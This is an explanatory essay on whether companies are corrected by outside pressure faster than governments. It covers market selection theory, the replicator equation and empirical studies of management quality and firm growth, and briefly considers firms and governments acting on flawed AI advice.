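# Do firms face faster outside correction than governments?

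## The claim, and how the speed of correction can be measured

Outside correction is a change that people or pressures outside an organisation force on one of its decisions, its leader or the whole organisation. For example, customers can stop buying a company's product, and voters can turn a government out of office. Economists and political writers have long argued that companies are corrected sooner and more reliably than governments. If they are right, a company that follows bad advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is less dangerous than a government that follows the same advice.

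The argument is much older than the AI systems people now apply it to. John Cowperthwaite, Hong Kong's financial secretary from 1961 to 1971, made it in his first speech in the post. He said that businessmen deciding separately would do less harm than a government deciding centrally, even if they were often wrong, and that "the harm is likely to be counteracted faster" (quoted in Hong Kong Centre for Economic Research [HKCER], 2011). The economist Arnold Kling went further in *Learning Economics* (2004). He wrote that even if markets were wrong nine times out of ten and governments were right nine times out of ten, markets would still do better over time because they correct their mistakes more quickly (reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2016).

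David Boaz of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, gave the best-known example. On April 23, 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its main product with a new formula, New Coke. Many customers disliked it, and the company brought the old formula back on July 11, 79 days later. Boaz compared those 79 days with the length of the Vietnam War (14 years by his count), alcohol prohibition in the United States (13 years) and federal control of airline prices and routes (47 years). The John Locke Foundation (2015), a free-market group, repeated the comparison and added that officials lack any feedback loop.

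In the strongest version of the skeptical claim, a firm that errs starts to lose customers within weeks. Its lenders ask for better terms or refuse to renew its loans, its share price falls until a bidder finds the firm cheap enough to buy, and its board looks for a new chief executive. All of this happens within months or a few years, whereas a government that errs can wait for the next election, when voters must judge everything it has done with a single vote. *Democracy as a competitive discovery process* (Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis, 2025) recounts that the economist Ludwig von Mises called the market a daily plebiscite for this reason.

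The AI version of the claim concerns AI-steered decisions, whose content comes mainly from an AI system, whoever signs them. Suppose that a retailer's chief executive lets an AI system set prices, that a finance minister lets one design a tax, and that both systems do the job badly. The skeptic expects the retailer to find out from its sales figures and the minister to find out much later, if at all. Econlib's *The Virtues of Failing Fast* gives the example of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable AI device that buyers were returning faster than the company could sell it. This example shows less about AI advice than it seems to, because those buyers were judging the AI product itself, whereas a retailer's customers see only the price and not the adviser behind it.

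### Who can correct a firm, and who can correct a government

In a large company the owners and the managers are mostly different people. Chief executives who are neither founders nor founders' heirs often hold at most a percent or two of the shares, according to *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer 2025), a history of how economists have thought about controlling managers. Mistakes therefore cost a manager far less than they cost the owners, so other people have to correct them. Customers can buy from rivals. Lenders can write conditions into a loan or decline to renew it. Shareholders can sell, or vote against the management. A bidder can buy enough shares to take control and bring in new managers. The board of directors, which the shareholders elect, hires and dismisses the chief executive. The board is a borderline case because it is outside the chief executive's office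 but inside the company, so when it dismisses a chief executive, that is outside correction of the leader but self-correction by the company.

These powers differ a good deal in speed. Jensen's *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993), a presidential address to the American Finance Association, compared them. He thought product markets were certain to discipline firms, but slowly, and often too late to save much of the enterprise. Boards, in his view, reacted too late and then took too long, and the law and regulation were too blunt. He thought only pressure from the capital markets, mainly takeovers and heavy borrowing, brought change quickly, within one and a half to three years. His view that customers, on whom Boaz relies, are a slow force counts against the skeptical claim, because he was among the strongest academic advocates of market discipline. But he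 was also making a case for takeovers, and he drew mostly on the histories of large American companies with a cushion of cash that a small restaurant with bad food lacks.

Voters have the most obvious power to correct a government, but they can use it only at intervals. In many countries, parliament can bring down a cabinet, and elsewhere it can refuse money or block legislation. Courts can strike down a law or an order once somebody brings a case. Most governments also borrow, and investors who doubt a policy can demand higher interest before they buy the next bond.

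The skeptical claim tends to consider only the voters on that list. Cowen and colleagues, who argue that political and economic competition work in comparable ways, object that voting is only one way people put pressure on a government. Opinion polls, lobbying, disputes within parties, the news media and judges also exert pressure all year round. Elections for different offices can fall at different times, so some part of the government faces voters fairly often. This is a fair correction to the idea that a government gets no feedback for four years, but a government may receive signals between elections without acting on them.

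### Leaving and complaining

Firms and governments also receive different kinds of complaint. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving it ("exit") and protesting from within ("voice"). A diner unhappy with a restaurant can stop going, which is exit, or complain to the manager, which is voice. Exit is the main response in consumer markets but is mostly unavailable against a government. CORE Econ's *The parallels between political and economic competition* points out that a taxpayer cannot take her business to another tax office. She can vote for another party, which is a form of exit, but until the election she has only voice.

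Exit is easy and quick, and it hurts the firm, but it carries very little information. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections* (Hirschman 1974) contrasts the detail in a spoken complaint with the silence of a departure. A firm that loses a tenth of its customers knows that something is wrong but may not know what. If several suppliers are equally bad and unhappy customers circulate among them, no firm learns even that, because each gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and its sales figures show no problem. Hirschman thought that whether people leave or complain depends partly on the kind of fault, so that buyers leave when a food tastes worse but protest when it endangers their health.

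Customers' freedom to leave at once, which makes companies look easy to correct, can also reduce the chance that a company fixes a mistake and survives. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and their complaints would have been the most useful. A firm may then fail before anyone has told it about a fault it could have repaired.

### From error to change

The path from mistake to correction has four stages: someone makes an error, the error becomes visible, someone with power over the organisation acts, and the organisation changes. Delays can occur at any stage after the first.

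Jensen's tire industry case shows the whole sequence. Radial tires last three to five times as long as the type they replaced, so once drivers had adopted them, the world needed far fewer tires. Jensen estimated that capacity had to fall by two-thirds. GenCorp, the parent company of General Tire, closed one old plant in Texas, but it also spent more on research and invested heavily in high-performance and light-truck tires. Earnings were poor across the industry, so General Tire's poor earnings did not show that it in particular should leave. Then a takeover attempt left GenCorp with heavy debt, and in 1987 it sold the tire business to the German manufacturer Continental for about $625 million.

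The skeptical claim looks most secure at the second step, when the error becomes visible. In lines from *Intellectuals and Society* that DBx (2023) quotes on the Cafe Hayek blog, Thomas Sowell observed that politics has few signals as plain as "red ink on the bottom line". If voters do not understand what caused a disaster, the officials responsible may never answer for it, and admitting the mistake could end their careers. Much of this is hard to dispute, but a loss shows that a firm is in trouble without showing which decision caused it, and General Tire's managers could blame the state of the whole industry. Jensen added that firms often do not know their own costs well, let alone their competitors', so the highest-cost producer may not realise that it should be the one to close.

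The third step needs a person with both the power and a reason to use it. Jensen found that managers generally put off closing a losing operation for as long as other income can pay for it. General Motors avoided any major change of strategy for over a decade. Its board removed the chief executive only in 1992, after the company had reported losses of $6.5 billion for 1990 and 1991. The fourth step can be slow even when everybody agrees. The food company General Mills, for example, needed more than ten years to redirect its business without outside pressure. Jensen's figure of one and a half to three years for changes that capital markets bring about seems to cover only this fourth step, not the years the error went uncorrected before a bidder appeared.

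### Delay, reach, false corrections and depth

Correction delay is the time between an error and the change that ends it. The delay starts at the error, not at its discovery, because otherwise an organisation that hid its mistakes well would seem to correct them quickly.

Reach is the share of errors that a mechanism ever corrects. Boaz's comparison doesn't measure reach. He counted government policies that were still in force, such as the war on drugs, but his only corporate example is a mistake that had already ended. Companies also have ongoing mistakes, which a list of finished episodes leaves out.

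A false correction removes a decision, a leader or an organisation that was not at fault. A board may dismiss a capable chief executive because demand fell across the industry, and voters may punish a government for a recession that began abroad. It is often hard to tell whether a correction was false. GenCorp's chairman told a congressional subcommittee in 1988 that the company had been taking "a rational, long-term approach" before the takeover attempt forced it to sell assets and lay off about 550 people. Jensen thought the extra investment had been a waste for society. If the chairman was right, the sale was a false correction. Without a measure of false corrections, a rule that dismissed every chief executive on December 31 would look excellent, because no leader's errors could outlast the year.

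The depth of a correction is whether it changes a decision, a leader or a whole organisation. Coca-Cola reversed a decision about a recipe, General Motors lost its leader, and General Tire lost its independence. Boaz's list runs from airline regulation to Soviet communism, which he put at 74 years, but the fall of a political system is a much deeper change than the return of a soft drink. The natural counterpart to Coca-Cola's reversal on New Coke would be a minister withdrawing an unpopular rule.

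Many studies count departures and never identify errors, so a further quantity is useful. The annual removal rate is the chance that a leader, policy or organisation still in place at the start of a year is gone by its end. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 companies of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, lost their independence during the takeover boom of the 1980s. That leaves 357 survivors. Dividing 143 by 500 and then by ten years gives 2.9 percent a year, but this is slightly too low, because the group at risk shrinks as firms leave it. The constant rate *h* that turns 500 firms into 357 over ten years satisfies

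(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 357/500,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percent a year. At that rate about half the firms would still be independent after twenty years, and this was an exceptionally active decade for takeovers.

By the same arithmetic, a government that faces an election every four years and loses half the time has an average removal rate of about 16 percent a year, although nearly all of the risk falls in the fourth year. Neither figure is a rate of correction, because bidders buy well-run companies as well as badly run ones, and governments lose elections for reasons unrelated to their mistakes.

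### Why speed settles little by itself

Kling's claim about markets that err nine times in ten can serve as a test. Suppose that every error does the same harm per day and is eventually corrected. A firm that is wrong 90 percent of the time then spends less time in error than a government that is wrong 10 percent of the time only if its correction delay is less than one-ninth as long. New Coke and Prohibition easily meet this condition, since Prohibition's 13 years were about sixty times New Coke's 79 days. General Motors does not, because a company that takes ten years to change course would meet it only against a government whose mistakes lasted more than ninety years.

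The assumption that every error ends in correction does even more of the work. Let *r* be a mechanism's reach, *d* its average delay on the errors it catches, and *L* the time for which an error lasts if the mechanism misses it. The average life of an error is then

*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *L*.

Suppose one mechanism corrects a fifth of all errors, each in six months, and another corrects nine-tenths, each in four years. If uncorrected errors last 20 years, the average error lasts 16.1 years under the first mechanism and 5.6 under the second. A researcher who timed only the corrected errors would find the first mechanism eight times as fast and recommend it, even though errors last almost three times as long under it on average.

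The skeptical claim therefore depends on whether outside pressure works with a shorter delay on firms than on governments, at similar reach and depth and without many more false corrections. Anecdotes about fast reversals cannot settle this. The claim also relies on an inference from past evidence, nearly all of which concerns mistakes that people made with human advisers, while competing with firms and parties that had made up their own minds. Cowperthwaite's businessmen each used their own judgment, which was why one could benefit from another's error. If competing firms take their advice from the same AI system, a customer who leaves one of them may meet the same mistake at the next, and the mistake may not show up in sales figures.

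## How competition is supposed to remove error

Competition can make a mistake less common even if no firm notices making it. If firms with a bad practice shrink or close while firms with a better one grow, the bad practice covers less and less of the industry. Economists call this market selection, and it is much of the reason people are confident that companies' errors do not last.

The modern theory grew out of a dispute in the 1940s between Richard Lester, who denied that businessmen make the cost calculations found in economics textbooks, and Fritz Machlup, who said they did. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both positions irrelevant (Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*).

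### Survivors need not know why they survive

Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a manager cannot know which action will be the most profitable, because under uncertainty every action has a range of possible results. But profitable firms stay in business and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever mixture of reasoning and luck produced their results.

He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has filling stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the fuel supplies then move to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again. The traffic has adjusted to new conditions although nobody has changed route.

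When wages rise, the average firm in an industry can end up using less labour even if every employer truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour for each machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive.

Market selection doesn't require a board, a lender or a bidder to work out which decision caused a loss. But a firm's survival depends on how it performs relative to its competitors. Alchian compared this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". If every firm in an industry makes the same mistake, none loses its place to another because of it, so market selection can remove only mistakes that some competitors avoid.

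Luck also keeps some firms alive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and we can't judge how lucky without knowing how many firms started.

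Alchian allowed that managers try to learn. They copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or accounting ratio. They copy imperfectly, and some of the differences turn out to be improvements. He compared imitation in an economy to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

He had less faith in trial and error, because it leads to the best practice only if a manager can tell whether each trial succeeded and if every step is an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, he wrote, can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. If conditions change between trials, the manager can't compare the results, and "trial and error becomes survival or death". A firm that gets frequent sales figures therefore won't necessarily learn quickly.

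### From surviving to behaving as if every choice were right

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists may treat the firms they observe as if they maximised profit, even if no manager has ever tried to. He argued that a firm that happens to behave like a rational, well-informed profit seeker will prosper and gain the means to expand. Any other firm will lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more.

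*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes Alchian's version as much milder, because he expected firms to be better than their rivals but not necessarily the best possible. Stephen Enke, a colleague of Alchian's, took a position between the two. In a 1951 passage that Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*, he expected that among firms in active competition with one another, only those at or near the optimum would survive in the long run.

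If Friedman is right, a practice that has lasted in an industry is probably not a mistake, but if Alchian is right, it may be a serious mistake that no rival has yet avoided.

A theory of selection also needs to explain what stays the same in a firm from year to year. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter offered an explanation in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They described a firm as a set of capabilities and decision rules, which they called routines. A supermarket's rule for reordering milk and an insurer's procedure for checking a claim are both routines. Employees repeat routines without working out each time whether they are the best available. Firms sometimes search for better ones by experimenting or copying a rival, and the more profitable routines spread as the firms that use them expand.

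In this account, a bad routine can disappear because the firm finds a better one, copies one, or loses business to firms that have one. Only the third is market selection, and the firm may survive the first two.

### How long a worse practice lasts

A short calculation gives the speed of market selection. Suppose that an industry contains several types of firm, each with its own routine, and that the total sales of type *i* grow at a constant rate *f*ᵢ, which is its fitness. Let *s*ᵢ be the type's share of the market. The industry's sales then grow at the average rate *f̄*, in which each type counts in proportion to its share. Since a share is one type's sales divided by the industry's sales, it grows at the difference between the two rates:

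d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

This is the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the make-up of a population changes. A type of firm can gain share while its sales fall, if other firms' sales fall faster.

Now take two types that start with half the market each, and let *g* be the gap between their growth rates. The ratio of the worse type's share to the better type's share starts at 1 and shrinks at the rate *g*. Once the worse type has only a tenth of the market, the ratio is one to nine. The time *t* that this takes satisfies

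e^(−*gt*) = 1/9, so *t* = ln 9 / *g* ≈ 2.2 / *g*.

The worse type takes about 110 years to fall to a tenth of the market if the gap is 2 percentage points a year, and 22 years if the gap is 10 points.

| Growth gap (points a year) | Years from a half to a tenth | Years from a half to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 460 |
| 2 | 110 | 230 |
| 5 | 44 | 92 |
| 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 20 | 11 | 23 |

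Selection is even slower when a better practice is new. If the practice starts with 1 percent of the market and the gap is 10 points, it takes 46 years to reach half the market and another 22 to reach nine-tenths. At the start, when nearly everybody is making the mistake, the better practice gains only about a tenth of a percentage point of the market each year. These figures assume that firms neither learn nor copy, so they show how long an error would last if competition were the only thing removing it.

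The same equation shows how fast the industry as a whole improves. If each type's fitness stays constant, the average changes only because the shares change:

d*f̄*/d*t* = Σ *f*ᵢ *s*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) = Σ *s*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)².

The expression on the right is the variance of fitness among firms. The last step works because the share-weighted deviations from the average add up to zero. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the biological version of this result in 1930, and Levallois shows that Alchian had learned his statistics from Fisher's work.

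If two types of firm each hold half the market, a gap of 2 points between their growth rates raises the industry's average growth by a hundredth of a point a year. A gap of 10 points raises it by a quarter of a point, twenty-five times as much. As the worse type disappears, the variance shrinks and the improvement slows down. If all firms follow the same routine, the variance is zero and selection stops, however bad the routine is. Firms that share one AI adviser could come close to this.

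### The conditions behind the calculation

Competition can remove error through selection only if firms differ in lasting ways. If laggards copy the leaders within a year or two, the error disappears quickly, but through imitation rather than selection. If profits differ only through luck, this year's winners will expand but have no advantage next year.

Routines must be stable too. Suppose that firms with 1 percent of each type's sales slip into the other type's practice every year, perhaps because experienced staff leave. The worse type then stops shrinking at the share *s* where its losses to competition equal its net gain from these slips:

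*g* × *s* (1 − *s*) = 0.01 × (1 − 2*s*).

The worse practice settles at 29 percent of the market when the growth gap is 2 points, and at 9 percent when the gap is 10 points. Even a little drift therefore limits how much of the worse practice selection removes, as well as how quickly.

Profit must also affect growth, because a mistake that lowers a firm's profit does not otherwise reduce its market share. The owner of a profitable restaurant may prefer a higher income to a second restaurant, and the owner of an unprofitable one may keep it open with family money. If a profit gap of 10 points a year produces a growth gap of only 2 points, the worse type takes 110 years instead of 22 to fall to a tenth.

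Finally, the environment must be steady. If the advantage passes from one type of firm to the other every ten years, the type that is behind first falls from 50 percent of the market to 45 percent with a gap of 2 points, or to 27 percent with a gap of 10 points. Over the next ten years it climbs back to 50 percent, so the industry ends up where it started even though firms gained and lost customers the whole time.

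### Are firms enough like organisms?

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized the use of biological analogies to explain firms in 1952. She argued that people in firms act on purpose, and that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained. Alchian replied the next year that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy because readers of a draft found it helpful.

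Levallois suspects that this was partly an easy way out, but he also finds that Alchian's argument was mainly statistical and drew as much on physics as on Darwin. In a separate study of Penrose, Levallois suggests that her criticism involved social and cultural values as well as economic analysis. Those values may help explain why she objected, but they don't weaken her objection.

Alchian's reply seems sound as a defence of the theory's logic, because the replicator equation holds for any population whose members grow at different rates. But Penrose's point still affects the timing, because managers may deliberately abandon a bad practice decades before competition would have removed it. They may also abandon a good one. The years in the table therefore do not predict how long errors last in firms that are trying to improve.

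Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, raised a difficulty that Alchian's reply does not settle. Friedman had allowed a firm's behaviour to come from habit, chance or anything else. But a firm that does the right thing by chance this year has no particular tendency to do it again next year. By the time its profits have paid for a new factory, it may be running that factory badly. Selection needs something that keeps behaviour constant for long enough, and Winter and Nelson later proposed that routines do this. But Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, still thought it unclear what in a market corresponds to genetic transmission.

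The other difficulty Winter raised was weak competition, because a firm with few rivals can make many mistakes and still earn the profit it needs to survive. Selection can even work against profit maximisers when rivals are few. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may outlast them by behaving "spitefully", accepting a loss to impose a larger one on its competitors.

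For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 90 minus the total number of units sold. If each firm sells 30 units, the profit per unit is 30 and each firm earns 900, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one of them sells 40 units instead, the profit per unit falls to 20. That firm now earns 800, but its rival earns only 600. If the firm with the higher profit grows faster, the firm that reduced its own profit will take over the market.

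### Do profit maximisers survive?

Even with many competitors, the firms that maximise profit may not be the ones that last. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) modelled a firm whose earnings vary at random. Its owner decides what to pay out and what to keep in reserve, and the firm fails when the reserve runs out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected value of future payouts, with later ones counting for less.

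Dutta and Radner proved that a firm whose owner maximises profit is certain to fail eventually. Each extra dollar in the firm's cash reserve adds less to future earnings than the one before, so beyond a certain level the owner pays out every further gain. The reserve never grows past that level, and a run of losses eventually uses it up. A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average has some chance of lasting forever.

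Suppose a firm has a reserve of five units. Each year, after paying regular dividends, it has a 60 percent chance of gaining one unit and a 40 percent chance of losing one. If it keeps all its gains, it has an 87 percent chance of never failing. If it pays out every gain that would take the reserve above five, it is certain to fail, after 74 years on average.

An owner who pays out less than the maximum still has to attract investors at the start. Dutta and Radner showed that he can whenever investors require a lower return than the best his firm could produce, because he can then meet their terms and still hold back some earnings. If firms are varied enough, nearly all those still in business after a long time are not maximising profit, even when new firms keep entering.

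Friedman's defenders can reply that "eventually" may be a very long time. With a reserve of ten units instead of five, the firm in the example lasts 800 years on average. Dutta and Radner also left open whether takeovers would alter their results. But their theorem weakens the inference from survival to good decisions. A company may outlive its rivals only because it kept more cash than its owners would have wanted, and Jensen thought companies with a cushion of cash were the slowest to change.

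Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached a result more favourable to Friedman. They left out random losses and studied owners who can expand only by reinvesting their own firm's revenue. Under fairly general conditions, an owner whose firm maximises profit drives out an equally patient owner whose firm earns consistently less.

The condition that owners be "equally patient" matters because each owner's fate depends on his return multiplied by the weight he gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. An owner who earns 4 percent and gives next year a weight of 0.95 has a product of 1.04 × 0.95 = 0.988, while one who earns 2 percent and gives next year a weight of 0.98 has a product of 1.02 × 0.98 ≈ 1.000. If these figures persist, the second owner takes over the market despite his lower return, because he reinvests more.

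Friedman's argument also requires the industry to end up working as well as it would if every firm had maximised profit from the start. Blume and Easley found that it may not. As firms with a profitable technique expand, their extra output lowers the price of their product, and a different technique becomes the profitable one. If prices respond strongly enough to output, the industry can go through such cycles forever. During these cycles, some people could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, and in one of their examples the economy produces less than its resources allow. Nelson and Winter had warned that market conditions might change how routines rank by profit, but their own simple model avoided this problem by holding prices fixed.

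### Selection among the people who supply the money

Firms can also raise money from outside investors, which might be expected to speed up correction. If all investors judged firms correctly and could trade freely against every risk, badly run firms would never get started, so there would be none for selection to remove. Blume and Easley explain in their survey that if some investors are wrong, a bad firm can last as long as its backers have money. Correction then depends on whether investors with mistaken beliefs go broke.

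Competition among investors moves wealth to those with accurate beliefs in the long run if markets allow people to trade against every risk and all investors are equally patient. If some of those trades are unavailable, the opposite can happen. Overly optimistic investors may bid up the price of an asset so far that investors with accurate beliefs prefer to spend their money now. Those investors then save too little to keep their share of the wealth, and the optimists end up owning most of it.

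*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models how quickly markets eliminate investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually disappear, but far too slowly for the process to be of much use. If investors differ even slightly in patience or attitude to risk, the mistaken ones can end up dominating the market.

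Selection is much faster in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), which models an economy where an investor can be wrong about each of many assets. In its calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 percent loses almost 95 percent of his wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11 percent a year. The number of assets seems to account for much of the difference, since earlier studies with a single asset found only modest losses. By analogy, a firm that gets many routines wrong should lose ground faster than a firm that gets one wrong, although the model covers investors, not firms.

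Even 25 years is long compared with the time between elections. The growth gap would have to be about 55 percentage points a year for a bad practice to fall from half the market to a tenth within one four-year term. Under the conditions above, the theory gives good reason to expect the worse practice to lose market share, but it takes the size of the growth gap as given. How quickly the practice declines therefore depends on how much firms differ in productivity and how strongly those differences affect their growth.

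## Why badly managed firms last

Plants that make the same product can differ widely in how much they get out of their workers and machines. The economist Chad Syverson found that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced four times as much per worker as the plant at the 10th. Part of the gap exists because better plants often have more equipment, but their total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs, was still almost twice as high. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, cite these figures and add that the gaps persist over time.

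Some of the measured gap could reflect higher prices, since researchers usually observe a plant's revenue rather than its output. But large gaps also appear among plants that make products such as cement and block ice, where quality hardly varies and researchers could see each plant's prices.

Plants therefore differ enough in productivity for market selection to favor some over others. If they gained or lost business in proportion to their productivity, a plant at the 10th percentile should be shrinking fast, yet every industry still has plants like it.

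### How researchers score management

Bad management is one possible reason for low productivity, but few managers will say that their own firm is badly run. To avoid this problem, Bloom and Van Reenen (2006), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, used telephone interviews with plant managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, held in the summer of 2004. The managers did not know they were being scored. The interviewers, who were business students, knew each firm's name but nothing about its finances. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted people, and kept asking for examples until they could judge what it actually did.

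They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, covering how it ran the factory floor, monitored work, set targets and rewarded employees, and averaged these into a management score. American firms averaged 3.37, German 3.32, French 3.13 and British 3.08. These differences were small compared with those within each country. More than half of all the variation was between firms in the same country and industry.

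The consulting firm McKinsey devised the scoring grid, so a high score might mean only that a firm does what consultants like. Bloom and Van Reenen checked the scores against company accounts and share prices. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, grew faster and had higher market values. The link with productivity was no weaker in France and Germany than in Britain and America. Taken one at a time, 12 of the 18 practices were clearly linked to productivity, two were weakly linked, and four showed no reliable link.

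The scores are also noisy. When a second interviewer called a different manager at 64 of the firms, the two scores had a correlation of 0.73. Bloom, Genakos and colleagues (2012), in *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, repeated the check on 222 firms and found a correlation of only 0.51. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between plants in the same firm. But the noise also means that some firms with very low scores were probably not as bad as a single interview suggested.

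Even so, about 6.5 percent of the firms in the first survey scored 2 or less. A firm with such a score hardly monitors its work, has ineffective targets, and gives employees little reason to do well. These were established companies in rich countries, and the median firm in the survey employed 700 people.

Better management explains part of the productivity gap between firms, but how much is uncertain. In Bloom and Van Reenen's sample, a firm at the 75th percentile of management had total factor productivity 3 to 7.5 percent higher than one at the 25th. The gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of productivity itself was 32 percent. A different statistical method raised the management effect to almost 22 percent, but it required assuming that competition and family control affect productivity only through management. In a 2016 paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that management accounts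 for about 30 percent of the productivity gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

### Do better firms grow faster?

By 2012 Bloom and colleagues had matched management scores to the accounts of 2,927 manufacturers. A firm that scored one point higher grew its sales about 6.7 percentage points a year faster than similar firms. Of all the firms, 2.4 percent went bankrupt or into liquidation by the end of the data, usually 2010, and the rate was 1.1 percentage points lower for each extra point of management score. On these numbers, a firm one point below average still had about a 96 percent chance of staying in business.

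The difference in growth therefore matters more than the difference in closures, but it takes decades to shrink badly managed firms' market share. If half of an industry scores one point below the other half and the growth gap of 6.7 percentage points lasts, the replicator equation implies that the worse half will take 33 years to fall to a tenth of the market. A one-point difference in scores is large. If the halves differed by one standard deviation, or 0.66 points, the same decline would take 49 years.

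*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) directly tested the link between productivity and growth, using the accounts of 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007.

They began by dividing each industry's productivity growth into two parts. The "within" part comes from firms becoming more productive, and the "between" part comes from jobs moving to firms that are already more productive. Suppose two firms have equal workforces, and one makes 80 units per worker while the other makes 120. The industry average of 100 would rise to 102 if each firm made 2 more units per worker (within), or if a tenth of the weaker firm's jobs moved to the stronger firm (between).

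In the median industry, nearly all productivity growth came from firms that raised their own productivity. Market selection should also produce a lot of growth by moving jobs to more productive firms, but this accounted for only 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Britain. In Germany the figure was minus 1 percent, so jobs moved very slightly towards less productive firms.

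Dosi and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in sales growth among firms was explained by productivity. In the median industry, productivity explained between 14 percent of the variation in Britain and 19 percent in France. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. A firm that was 10 percent more productive this year typically grew about 2 percent faster, but one that had been 10 percent more productive last year grew about 2 percent slower. For a firm that was 10 percent more productive in both years, the two effects roughly cancelled.

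This is a problem for the theory of market selection, because in the replicator equation a steady advantage brings a steady gain in market share. Even the reward for improving may be smaller than it looks. When a firm wins a large order, its sales and output per worker both jump that year, even if its management hasn't improved. Dosi and colleagues also thought their method was more likely to overstate the effect of productivity than understate it.

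The study captures only part of what competition does, because the researchers could not tell a firm that had closed from one whose accounts were missing, and so tested growth only among firms that stayed in the data. The American firms in the study were all publicly listed. The researchers found somewhat stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms, which suggests that a sample of large firms understates selection.

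Good practices are supposed to raise a firm's profits, which then let it grow. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, an earlier study of Italian and French manufacturers, Secchi and co-authors (2010) found that more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits. But neither efficiency nor profits had much to do with how fast the firms grew. The owners of the more efficient firms seem not to have used their higher profits to gain market share.

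These results are compatible with the faster growth of well-managed firms because growth is so erratic. The standard deviation of annual sales growth in Dosi and colleagues' data was about 20 percent in France and 40 percent in Britain. A firm one standard deviation better in management grows about 4.4 percentage points faster. If that figure applied to these French and British firms, management would explain only about 1 to 5 percent of the variation in their growth. A badly managed firm could easily have a good year, or several, without its sales showing that anything was wrong.

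In the United States, the connection between productivity and growth also seems to have weakened. In a 2020 article, Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported that jobs move between businesses less than they did a few decades ago because employment at each business has become less responsive to its productivity. They also found that productivity shocks had come to differ more from one business to another, so the decline did not come from businesses becoming more alike.

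### When a better firm buys the plant

A badly run plant can improve without losing customers to a rival if a better-managed firm buys it. Takeovers also threaten managers of firms that nobody has bought yet, but the effect on plants that change hands is easier to measure.

In *Management and Firm Dynamism*, Bloom, Hartley and colleagues (2025) linked US Census Bureau surveys, each covering about 32,000 manufacturing plants, to records of which firm owned each plant. Better-managed firms bought and opened more plants for their size. They also sold and closed more, but on balance they expanded. Over five years, though, most firms opened few plants of their own, typically between 1 and 4 percent of the number they already had.

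After a purchase, plants adopted some of the buyer's management practices. When the buyer had a higher management score than the seller, the plant's score rose by about 31 percent of the difference within the five-year period, and revenue per worker also rose more. In international data, firms bought by a group whose management was one standard deviation better had about 14 percent more revenue afterwards than the average target. They also used less capital and, after a few years, fewer workers. These plants hadn't already been improving before the purchase, which makes it more likely that the new owner was responsible for the gains.

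The researchers then built a model of the economy to estimate what would happen without mergers or acquisitions. In the model, part of a firm's management quality comes from its top managers and spreads to every plant it owns. The rest is specific to each plant, which can improve it by spending money on training or advice. They chose the model's unknown values so that simulated firms behaved like the real ones.

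Allowing plants to change owners raised average management quality in the simulation from 0.54 to 0.62 and average output from 3.62 to 4.15, both increases of about 15 percent. A ban on ownership changes would therefore lower the higher figures by about 13 percent, slightly less than the 15 percent given in the paper's summary. In another simulation, customers became less sensitive to price, which weakened competition. Output fell by 10 percent because badly managed plants closed more slowly and well-managed ones expanded less.

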